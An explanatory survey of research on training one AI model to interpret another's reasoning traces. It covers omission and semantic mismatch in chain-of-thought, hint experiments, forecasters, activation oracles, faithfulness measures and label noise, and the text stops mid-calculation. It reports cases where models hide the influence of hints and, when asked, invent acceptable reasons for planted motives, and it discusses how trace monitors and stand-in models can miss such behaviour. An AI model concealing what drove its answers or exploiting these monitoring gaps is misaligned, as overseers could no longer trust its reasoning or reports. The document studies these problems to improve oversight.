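# How faithfully one AI model can interpret another's reasoning traces

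## Reasoning traces and the models trained to read them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. In the trace, the model may restate the question, try a calculation, express doubt about the result and start again, sometimes for thousands of words, in what looks like ordinary English. Developers and outside evaluators read traces to find out why a model did what it did, and they run automatic monitors over them to catch misconduct. Both uses depend on the trace accurately reflecting the process that produced the answer, and often it doesn't. Researchers have therefore begun to train second models to interpret the first. The model under study is called the target, and a reader is a second model that takes in the target's text or internal states and reports or predicts something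 about the target.

The need for such readers has grown during 2026. OpenAI reported in September that the traces of its GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without producing a trace. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful systems. Davies and Bearman (2026) collected these disclosures in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They also cite a report on misbehaving agents in which OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' traces, presumably because few people could follow the originals.

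### How a model produces a trace

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the sequence so far, runs one round of computation over it (a forward pass), and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If S₀ is the prompt and M the model, each round gives

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

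where ⊕ means "with this token added at the end". After some hundreds or thousands of rounds the model closes the trace and writes its answer by the same procedure. Because the draw is usually random, the same prompt can lead to different traces and different answers.

The trace helps because a forward pass has a fixed depth. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain that a single pass cannot carry out a search whose length depends on the problem, because it cannot choose each step based on the last and stop when done. Writing out intermediate results overcomes this limit. In an idealised analysis they cite, a model that can write a given number of steps can simulate any computation of that many steps.

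A model can use its reasoning trace even if the text doesn't explain anything. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. The person would write down results, skip most of the thinking behind them, and use private abbreviations. The paper also gives a numerical example. A program that computes the Catalan numbers (a sequence from counting problems) one at a time writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before it reaches 42. It needs all of those values, but they don't show the rule. A program that adds ten to each number it writes and subtracts ten when it reads would leave 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and work equally well.

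That argument is hypothetical, and it matters only if traces affect what a model outputs. They do. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave out an obvious member, such as Einstein. The obvious member appeared in over 99 percent of ordinary responses, but in only 7 to 44 percent after the insertion, depending on the model and the wording.

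### A question with a planted hint

A made-up example shows where a reader of traces can go wrong. A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05, and on the way it stands in a station for 25 minutes. How long is it in motion? The options are (A) 2 h 35 min, (B) 3 h, (C) 3 h 25 min and (D) 3 h 50 min. The right answer is B, and the target gives it in ten runs out of ten. Now someone adds a sentence to the prompt: "A professor of transport engineering thinks the answer is C." The target answers C in eight runs out of ten. One of those eight traces goes like this:

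> From 9:40 to 13:05 is 3 hours 25 minutes. The stop takes 25 minutes. Wait, let me check the subtraction. Yes, 3:25. A stop is a normal part of a train journey, so I should not take it off. That gives C.

A person who reads this will conclude that the target can subtract but misunderstood "in motion", and may reword the question. That diagnosis is wrong, because removing the professor eliminates the error.

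Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, use the term naive reading for interpreting a trace as general English, without having learned how the particular model uses words. People read this way, and so does a powerful language model that has had no practice on the target. The paper names two ways this fails. One is omission, where a factor that changed the answer never appears in the trace, as with the professor. The other is semantic mismatch, where the steps shown are not the ones that produced the answer. Suppose someone cuts the train trace after each sentence and lets the target finish it many times. The chance of ending at C might be 80 percent before the first sentence, rise to 97 percent at "Wait, let me check the subtraction", and stay there. The sentence about the stop would then have had no effect on that chance, even though it looks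 like the decision.

### Omission: what the trace leaves out

Researchers usually measure omission with the hint test, which goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of it on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from a broad academic benchmark and 198 from a set of graduate-level science problems. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all favouring the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another was a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. Three more placed the option in fake metadata, an automatic grader's key, or a stolen answer key, and the last moved it to first place.

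Young counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed, and changed to the hinted option. The five hints that consisted of text did this 10,276 times. For each case a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, read the trace and decided whether its reasoning depended on the hint. It found such an acknowledgment in 69.7 percent of cases, so three traces in ten left out something that had changed the answer. The rate ran from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best, with almost no relation to size. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

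| Hint | Traces that acknowledge it, by the Sonnet judge | By keywords, then a panel of three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader's key | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The right-hand column comes from a second method that Young applied to the same traces, and the professor's row shows how much the choice of judge can change the result. The keyword rule accepts any trace that mentions what the professor believes, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the hint influenced the reasoning. A trace that read "the professor thinks C, but I will work it out myself" and then reached C through a bad argument would pass the keyword rule but could well fail the Sonnet judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of twelve models under one method and seventh under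 the other, so Young is too generous in considering the ranking stable.

Even by the lenient count, about one influenced trace in six contains no acknowledgment of the hint, which is a rough lower bound. The share may be higher for subtler hints, since Young's were explicit. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) that used less explicit wording. The estimate could also be somewhat too high, because each question had only one unhinted run and a few of the changed answers may be ordinary variation.

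Traces are still far more informative than final answers. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5 percent of Young's traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of the final answers.

### Mismatch: which steps mattered

Mismatch is harder to measure, because someone must first establish which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did it by brute force. They collected solutions to mathematics problems from small models of the Qwen3 family, cut each solution into steps at the blank lines, and at every cut had the model finish the solution 50 times. The share of runs that reach the original answer estimates the chance of that answer from that point on. A step's importance is the change it makes:

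importance of a step = P(same answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given the text before it).

They call a step consequential if they are at least 95 percent confident that it raised or lowered the chance by more than 0.1. About 2 percent of steps qualified in the solutions they used to test their judges.

Two steps from one geometry solution show the difficulty. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again. In the second, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-doubt, but only the second changed the probability of the final answer, raising it from about 52 to about 94 percent.

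Du and colleagues then asked language models of up to 32 billion parameters to rate the importance of each step from the text. They measured how well the ratings ranked consequential steps above the others, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where chance is about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels are estimates from 50 runs, so they calculated a ceiling by predicting the labels from half of the runs. The best judge reached about a ninth of that ceiling on the main test set and a sixth on problems from a separate competition.

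Fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on examples of one task, improved predictions of importance. The fine-tuned models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions that ended in a right answer, where the ceiling was 0.51 to 0.64. The higher scores may come partly from a shortcut, since wrong solutions often depend on the last step, where the model states its answer, and that step is easy to spot.

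So the text contains more information about how important each step is than an untrained reader extracts, though even trained readers recovered little from correct solutions. These judges are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may do better. Most of the solutions also came from models with their long-reasoning mode switched off to save computation. A step that the answer depends on can still have an importance of zero, because writing it changes no probabilities if the model would reliably have written the same intermediate result anyway.

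Another experiment by Du and colleagues links mismatch to omission. They gave a small model, this time with long reasoning switched on, 100 stories in which someone had behaved badly and asked it who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 percent of the responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning a step that did much to settle the verdict. When the prompt included a hint favouring the opposite verdict, the share fell to 15 percent.

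### Three kinds of second model

The easiest remedy would be to ask the target why it answered as it did. Hao and colleagues tried this after their insertions. When the planted reason was outrageous (hatred of humans), the three models acknowledged it in 1, 5 and 18 percent of cases, and otherwise tended to make up a more acceptable reason. They acknowledged milder reasons in 14, 35 and 71 percent of cases. Using a second model to interpret the trace at least avoids relying on the target's account of itself.

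**A reader of the text** receives the same prompt, trace and answer as a naive reader, but researchers have fine-tuned it on many traces from one target, each paired with a measured fact about that target's behaviour. It can therefore learn which behaviours the target's phrases go along with, whatever those phrases mean in English. It usually outputs a number. The Behavior Forecasters of Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, for instance, estimate how likely the target is to repeat its answer, or how much each part of the prompt contributed to that answer. For the train question, a good forecaster would return about 0.8 for the chance of a repeated answer and a figure near 1 for the contribution of the sentence about the professor.

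Researchers often grade such numbers by rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A reader that predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 when the true values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gets a perfect score, so a high rank correlation does not mean the predictions are accurate.

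**A reader of the activations** bypasses the trace. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each token and layer on the way to the next token. One design, from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), turns one such list into an English description. Karvonen and colleagues introduced another in *Activation Oracles* (2025), and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) defines these oracles as fine-tuned language models that answer questions in natural language about another model's activations. At the words "I should not take it off" in the train trace, either design might produce a phrase about deferring to an expert, which appears nowhere in the trace.

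**A student** is a model trained to imitate the target, called the teacher, by learning from its outputs. This training is called distillation. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In one, the student trains only on text the teacher has written; in the other, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies use distillation mainly to make small, cheap models out of large ones. Davies and Bearman note that developers hesitate to release raw traces partly because they fear rivals will distill their models.

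Given a prompt, a student produces its own trace and answer rather than a description of the teacher. Anyone who wants to use the student to learn about the teacher has to study the student's behavior and assume that the two models are alike in the relevant respects. Given the train question, a student may well produce the familiar sentence about stops being part of the journey. Testing whether it also learned the deference to professors would require removing the professor from the prompt and checking whether the student's answer changes.

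## What it would mean for an interpretation to be faithful

Suppose a reader summarises the train trace by saying that the target worked out the interval correctly, checked it, and then decided that a stop counts as part of the journey. That summary describes the trace accurately, but it is wrong about the target, which answered C because of the professor.

The gap between the target's computation and the trace it writes is easy to confuse with the gap between the target and the reader's report. An accurate summary of the trace adds no mistakes but repeats any that the trace contains. A reader can also be more accurate than the trace. For example, a forecaster that gave the professor's sentence its due weight would be right about the target after reading the same misleading trace. Testing whether a reader is faithful therefore means comparing its report with what the target does or computes,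 rather than with the trace.

### From the computation to the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give the gap between computation and trace a mathematical form. Write P for the prompt, R for the trace and Y for the final answer. In a faithful trace, whatever in the prompt bears on the answer travels from P through R to Y, with no shortcut from P to Y. This gives three conditions:

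- Sufficiency: H(Y | R) is low. H is entropy, here the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the trace is known.
- Completeness: I(P; Y | R) ≈ 0. Someone who already has the trace learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

Transcripts alone can't establish whether a reasoning trace was necessary for the model's answer, because that depends on what the model would have answered if the trace had been different. Testing this requires altering the trace, or blocking the model's access to it, and checking whether the answer changes.

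The measures built on these conditions don't always agree. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The entropy measure and two measures based on gradients (how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each token) ranked the models in the same order. A fourth measure, which compares the answer probabilities with and without access to the trace, showed a clear difference between the models but ranked them in the opposite order.

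The train trace could pass all three tests and still mislead, because the professor had influenced what the target wrote. The trace ends with "That gives C", which settles the answer, so the prompt adds nothing to it. If someone edited the trace to end in B, the target would probably answer B. Tests of this kind detect answers that bypass the trace, but they can miss a cause that shaped the trace without appearing in it.

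### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the standard vocabulary in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Either can occur without the other. Their example is a component trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. It learns what people consider a good reason, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to how the model reached those decisions. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that someone will reoffend.

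Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings should not be used to test faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation was true of the model, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. The same reasoning applies to using a language model to grade a reader's reports by how sensible they sound. Labels of the task's correct answer are also unsuitable, because an interpretation should account for the model's errors too.

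Usefulness is also separate from faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as a third dimension of quality. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and they make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents which words mattered to the model.

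They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space.

### Four claims of rising strength

A reader's report can claim more or less about the target, and each claim needs its own evidence.

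| The reader claims to know | Example for the train question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| What the target will answer | C, in about eight runs out of ten | Fresh runs on the same prompt |
| How the answer changes with the prompt | B, if the professor's sentence is missing | Runs on altered prompts |
| What caused the answer | Deference to an expert | Changes that separate this factor from its rivals |
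| How the target computed the answer | A signal for the expert's choice overrode the result of the subtraction | Interventions on the activations |

**Predicting the answer** is the weakest claim, and a reader can often do it without learning anything about the target. If the target is right 90% of the time, a reader that ignores the trace and solves every problem correctly will predict 90% of the target's answers. A test therefore needs a baseline, such as the same reader's accuracy without the trace.

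**Predicting the effect of a change** is harder because the reader has to correctly predict what the target would do on a prompt it hasn't received. A reader can solve the train problem without learning that the professor's sentence matters.

**Naming the cause** requires more than correctly predicting the effect of one deletion. Deleting the professor's sentence removes a title, a field of expertise and the letter C all at once. A reader that says the target deferred to an expert is making a narrower claim than that the sentence mattered. To test it, one could replace the professor with a first-year student and leave the letter in place. If the target still answers C, it was following the suggestion regardless of who made it. Deleting one item at a time can also miss causes altogether. If fake metadata in the prompt also pointed to C, removing either hint alone might not change the answer,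 and the test would wrongly suggest that neither hint mattered.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include **matching the mechanism** in their definition of faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they call an explanation faithful if it describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. A causal abstraction is a simpler model of a detailed system, together with a translation between the two. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the simple and detailed models must agree on what happens and on what would happen under each intervention. An explanation can therefore leave out most of the numbers in a network, provided the parts it keeps behave as the network does.

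Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four requirements. The stated steps must make a difference, the conclusion must depend on them, the trace must not omit any critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last requirement fits badly because a trace that makes a poor argument, such as "the professor says C, so I will say C", may well be faithful. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call the four requirements jointly necessary. The first three are enough for judging a model that reads another's traces.

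A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be convincing and still differ from the mechanism it used. Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it computed 36 + 59. They found some features that work like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and others that calculate. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A reader that repeated this description would correctly predict the sum, and how it changes when 59 becomes 58, but would be wrong about how the model adds.

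### Is prediction enough?

Many researchers would accept a reader that succeeds at the first two claims. Their tradition centres on simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how accurately someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. The paper credits Hase and Bansal (2020) with separating two versions. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input.

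Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, defend the counterfactual version as a measure of faithfulness. A faithful explanation, they argue, reveals the criteria by which a model decides, so it should help an observer predict decisions on related inputs. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

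If an observer predicts 80 percent of a model's answers without the explanations and 86 percent with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, meaning that the explanations removed 30 percent of the observer's errors. A negative value means that the explanations misled the observer. One advantage is that the measure keeps working as models improve, whereas tests that require a model to fall for a hint or make an error become less informative. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' own explanations gave gains between 0.11 and 0.37.

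The measure can also show that a plausible explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

In their paper on forecasting, Levy and colleagues go further and replace explanations with forecasts. They argue that people want to know how a system works largely so that they can predict what it will do, and that researchers already grade explanations by the forecasts they allow, so one might as well train a model to make the forecasts directly. They define a forecasting problem by a set of related prompts and a statistic of the target's answers to them, which the forecaster must estimate from a single run. Their forecasters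 estimate two quantities, which correspond to the first two claims in the table. Rerun consistency is the chance of getting the same answer again, and counterfactual sensitivity is the drop in that chance when part of the prompt is missing.

They also argue that the usual tools are poorly suited to reasoning models. Methods that use gradients to trace an output back through the network fail because each token is drawn at random. Methods that examine the model only when it gives its final answer miss what happened during the trace. Rerunning the target many times works, but it multiplies the compute needed for an already long run. A trained forecaster needs those runs only for its training data, and in their experiments it predicted the target better than much larger naive readers did.

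*State over Tokens*, an earlier paper by Levy and colleagues, provides some theory for this. It treats the text of a trace as a working state. Several different computations can leave the same state behind, so a trace does not determine how the model arrived at it. On this account, a trace is better evidence about what the model will do next than about how it produced the trace. This does not fully justify forecasting, because the state fixes what the target can do next in the same run, while the forecasts concern fresh runs that begin from the prompt and produce new traces. Whether a trace is informative about those runs is an empirical question. *State over Tokens* also leaves open whether training on human language inclines models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. If it does, naive reading would work better than the theory suggests. The paper also calls for researchers to decode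 the state, which a forecaster does not do. A good forecast shows that the trace carries the information, but not how the information is encoded.

Critics of prediction as a standard have several arguments. To begin with, Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rest on an unstated assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A small experiment shows how this can fail on ordinary inputs. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic modulo 97. Each example had a problem, one intermediate step and a result, such as

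2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model could compute the result from the intermediate step, or skip the step and work directly from the problem. Both methods give the same output on correct examples. But if someone overwrites the 18 with 30, a model that uses the step answers 11, while one that skips it still answers 96. Wang and colleagues found that models used the step when the training data was clean. When the researchers corrupted the step in a large enough share of the examples, models learned to ignore it.

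*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding point about self-driving systems that write out their reasoning. If the written steps control the car, the scene, the steps and the manoeuvre will be consistent. But consistency does not prove control, because the system may have chosen the manoeuvre in some other way and written steps to match. The direct test would be to replace "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the written steps and see whether the car turns.

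An observer's prediction can succeed without help from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that language models acting as observers can bypass the explanation and still predict well. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), observers given explanations by two untrained target models did no better than with the transcript alone. Measuring the gain over a baseline, as NSG does, guards against the simplest cases of crediting the explanation for predictions the observer could make without it.

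*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws on the interventionist view of causal explanation, in which explaining a state means making claims about what would happen if that state were different. A description that implies no such claims cannot turn out false, and some methods have produced the same explanations after researchers randomised the model's weights. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that an explanation can pass behavioural tests by naming the right cause even if the model did not consult that cause when it wrote the explanation. The model may, for example, have guessed well from general knowledge.

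Specifying what the interpretation is for resolves part of this dispute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats any explanation as a simpler stand-in that answers a chosen set of causal questions about a system, and measures its quality by the expected error over those questions. The four claims differ in which questions they cover. Someone who only needs to decide whether an answer is stable enough to use can rely on a forecaster tested on exactly that. Someone who wants to repair the target needs to know the cause in order to know what to change. Someone who wants to rule out a harmful tendency that has never appeared in tests needs evidence about the mechanism as well as behaviour on the tested prompts. A forecaster may also fail when circumstances change. For example, it may have learned that a certain phrase tends to accompany unstable answers, and that connection could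 vanish after the next round of training. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how well their forecasters work on tasks very unlike those in their training data.

Looking for a mechanism also leaves some doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that incompatible explanations can achieve the same expected error unless the questions are rich enough to tell them apart. An account of the mechanism needs to be tested with interventions that could refute it, just as a forecast needs to be tested on prompts where it could fail.

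### Same answers, different reasons

The problem is sharper when a student, or any other model, stands in for the target. Suppose a professor suggests an answer to each of 100 train questions with four options, and is right 90 times. Model T always gives the professor's answer, while model S ignores the professor and solves every problem correctly. The two agree on 90 questions, so S would seem to predict T quite well.

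If we now change every suggestion to a wrong option that the professor had not named before, T changes all 100 answers and S changes none, so their agreement drops from 90 questions to zero. They agreed earlier only because both usually gave the right answer, S by calculating it and T by trusting a well-informed professor.

Researchers at Meta measured how often something like this happens with real models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, wanted to know when an open model can explain a closed one. They used BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each question x they recorded a model's log-odds,

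ℓ(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

which is positive when the model leans towards yes and grows with its confidence. They then removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in log-odds, Δℓ. For a surrogate S and a target T they defined

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T),

attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T).

Here r² is the squared correlation, the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. Prediction fidelity is about the answers and belongs to the first of the four claims. Attribution fidelity is about which sentences the answers depend on and belongs to the second.

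Over all pairs, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. This attribution fidelity is well above the 0.175 that Chlenski and colleagues got after shuffling the attributions, but well below the ceiling of at least 0.913 they got by sampling again. When they removed single words, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity barely changed, at 0.719. Two models can therefore agree closely on the answers but much less on what the answers depend on.

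Some of that contrast comes from the way the comparison pools questions, however. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions. It was only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups that share a correct answer. The pooled figure is high largely because both models give high log-odds when the right answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no, which says little about whether they find the same questions hard. The medians over all pairs follow the same pattern:

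| BoolQ questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap between agreement on answers and agreement on reasons almost closes within a group, and it reverses among questions that both models get right. The reversal is partly a selection effect, because restricting the sample to those questions keeps only cases in which both log-odds have the same sign. The safer conclusion is that the pooled figure for answers is a bad guide to the figure for reasons, not that models always agree more on answers than on reasons.

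Similar internals were no better a guide to another model's attributions. In the open models, Chlenski and colleagues could inspect attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The median fidelity between two models' average attention patterns was 0.904, but one model's attention explained well under 1 percent of the variation in another's attributions. Evidence about internals supports a claim about the mechanism only if those internals drive the behaviour being explained.

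The study has clear limits as evidence about reasoning traces. It covers only questions with a short fixed list of answers, not open-ended text, and its models are old. It leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they don't expose the necessary probabilities. No one had trained one model of a pair to imitate the other for this purpose, so a student distilled from its target might do better.

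### What a stand-in can establish

A stand-in with a high fidelity score may still work differently from the target, because two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The stand-in may contain mechanisms that the target lacks, or lack some that the target has. The second possibility is more dangerous for safety work, because researchers could search the stand-in for circuits that produce deception and find none, even though the target has them. A positive finding is easier to use because it gives researchers something specific to look for in the target.

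The objection applies most directly to students and to simplified copies of a network. It does not apply to a forecaster that only returns numbers we can check against the target's behaviour. It would apply if someone examined the forecaster's internals and presented what they found as the target's reasoning. This is true even for the forecasters of Levy and colleagues, which start from the target's own weights, because training changes those weights.

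One reply is to test the mechanism directly, using the interchange interventions that Barez and colleagues suggest. A researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies one internal quantity from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Doing this in both the stand-in and the target would show whether both use the mechanism, but it requires access to the target's internals, which outsiders don't have when the model is closed.

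The other reply is to claim less. Chlenski and colleagues recommend validating a stand-in at the level of the intended claim, on the kind of behaviour to be explained. A student that matches the target's answers can be used to predict its answers on similar prompts. Showing that the target relies on the professor requires removing the professor from the target's own prompt, and claims about the target's circuits require interventions on those circuits.

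The same advice applies within a single level, as Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view of faithfulness would suggest. When Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o, they sorted the questions by how strongly any one sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen identified the passage sentence that influenced GPT-4o most in 82 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for a simple rule based on shared words and 29 percent for chance. In the remaining two thirds, it did so in 47 percent of cases. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to pick out the trustworthy cases.

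## Getting the right answers by re-running the target model

Anyone who trains or tests a reader needs the right answer for each example. Suppose a reader has to predict whether the target will answer C again on the train question, and the target, which draws its tokens at random, answers C in eight runs out of ten. A single extra run would give the label "no" a fifth of the time, and a reader that had correctly put the chance at 80 percent would then look wrong.

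Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, give the example of a model that has to name a random number between 1 and 100. From the same point partway through its trace, it might go on to answer 10, 37 or 86. It may well favour low numbers, but one continuation isn't enough to tell. They propose running the model many times on the same input and using the distribution of its outputs as the label, which requires no human annotators. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue more generally that claims about what caused an answer need a sample of traces, not just one.

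### The two labels

Levy and colleagues run the target ten times on every prompt. A parser extracts the final answer from each run, and two runs agree if these answers match, however different their traces. For a run whose answer appears in c of the n valid runs,

rerun consistency = (c − 1) / (n − 1).

Subtracting 1 leaves the run itself out of the count. In the train example, eight of ten runs answered C, so each of those eight gets 7/9 = 0.78. If the other two answered B, each of them gets 1/9 = 0.11. Traces from the same prompt can therefore have different labels.

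For counterfactual sensitivity, they delete one part of the prompt at a time, such as one statement in a logic puzzle, and run the target ten times on each shortened prompt. Let c_orig be the share of the original runs that give the usual answer, and c_removed the share that still give it after the deletion. Then

counterfactual sensitivity = (c_orig − c_removed) / c_orig,

with anything below 0 counted as 0. If the share falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the label is 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Deleting the professor's sentence takes the share of C from 0.8 to 0, which gives a label of 1. The cut-off at 0 loses some information. If deleting a sentence raises the share from 0.8 to 1, the formula gives −0.25 and the label becomes 0, so evidence against the answer looks the same as a sentence that makes no difference.

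Levy and colleagues keep a prompt only if at least five of its ten runs are valid, which roughly means that they finished and contain an answer the parser can find. Each shortened prompt must meet the same minimum. For counterfactual sensitivity, at least 70 percent of the original runs must also give the same answer, since otherwise ordinary variation could hide the effect of a deletion. This rule excludes questions on which the target's answers vary more, which are also the questions where a hint is likely to matter most. A good score on this task is therefore no evidence of how well a reader would do on those questions.

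For rerun consistency, Levy and colleagues discard a prompt if any of its runs reaches the 8,000-token limit. Between 98.6 and 99.8 percent of runs finish within the limit, depending on the dataset. At 98.6 percent, a prompt with ten runs would have a 13 percent chance of at least one run reaching the limit if long runs were spread evenly across prompts. The rule removes prompts on which the target sometimes reasons at length, and those may be the hardest to interpret.

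### How far to trust ten runs

The standard error of a share p measured from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With ten runs and a true rate of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, so measured values of 0.6 and 0.8 are both common. A counterfactual label combines two noisy shares, and the 0.67 in the example above has an error of about 0.16. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Noise of this size makes any cut-off unreliable for prompts near it. A prompt with a true rate of 0.7 fails the 70 percent rule about 35 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.6 passes it about 38 percent of the time. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied a similar problem with 1,023 mathematics questions, counting a question as hard if a small model solved it at most a tenth of the time. They estimated how well two independent rounds of runs would agree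 on which questions were hard, dividing the number counted as hard in both rounds by the number counted as hard in at least one. Agreement was 0.63 with eight runs per question and 0.73 with sixteen. Reaching 0.80 took about 40 runs, and they projected that 0.90 would take 242. These figures depend on how many questions lie near the cut-off, so they don't carry over directly to other data.

Agreement also depends on how the runs are combined. It was 0.88 when Chakma and colleagues pooled 128 runs into one estimate per question, but 0.79 when they split the same runs into four blocks and kept only the questions classed as hard in all four.

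Counting negative values as 0 also introduces a bias. Suppose a sentence has no effect, and the true share is 0.8 with or without it. The measured share will sometimes fall and sometimes rise by chance after the deletion, but only the falls count. With ten runs on each side and the 70 percent rule, the average label is about 0.09 instead of 0. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) had the same problem in *The Illusion of Robustness* when they measured the absolute size of changes in accuracy. They drew both the before and after results at random from the same pool of unaltered runs, calculated the apparent change, and subtracted its average from their findings. This method would also correct an average counterfactual label, but not the label of any one sentence.

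Label noise also limits the score that any reader can achieve. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, explains the limit in terms of reliability, R, which is the share of the variation in the labels that reflects real differences between examples. No predictor can be expected to correlate with the labels more strongly than √R. Suppose the true rates in a test set have a standard deviation of 0.2 and every label has an error of 0.145, as with ten runs at a true rate of 0.7. Then

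R = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.145²) ≈ 0.66,

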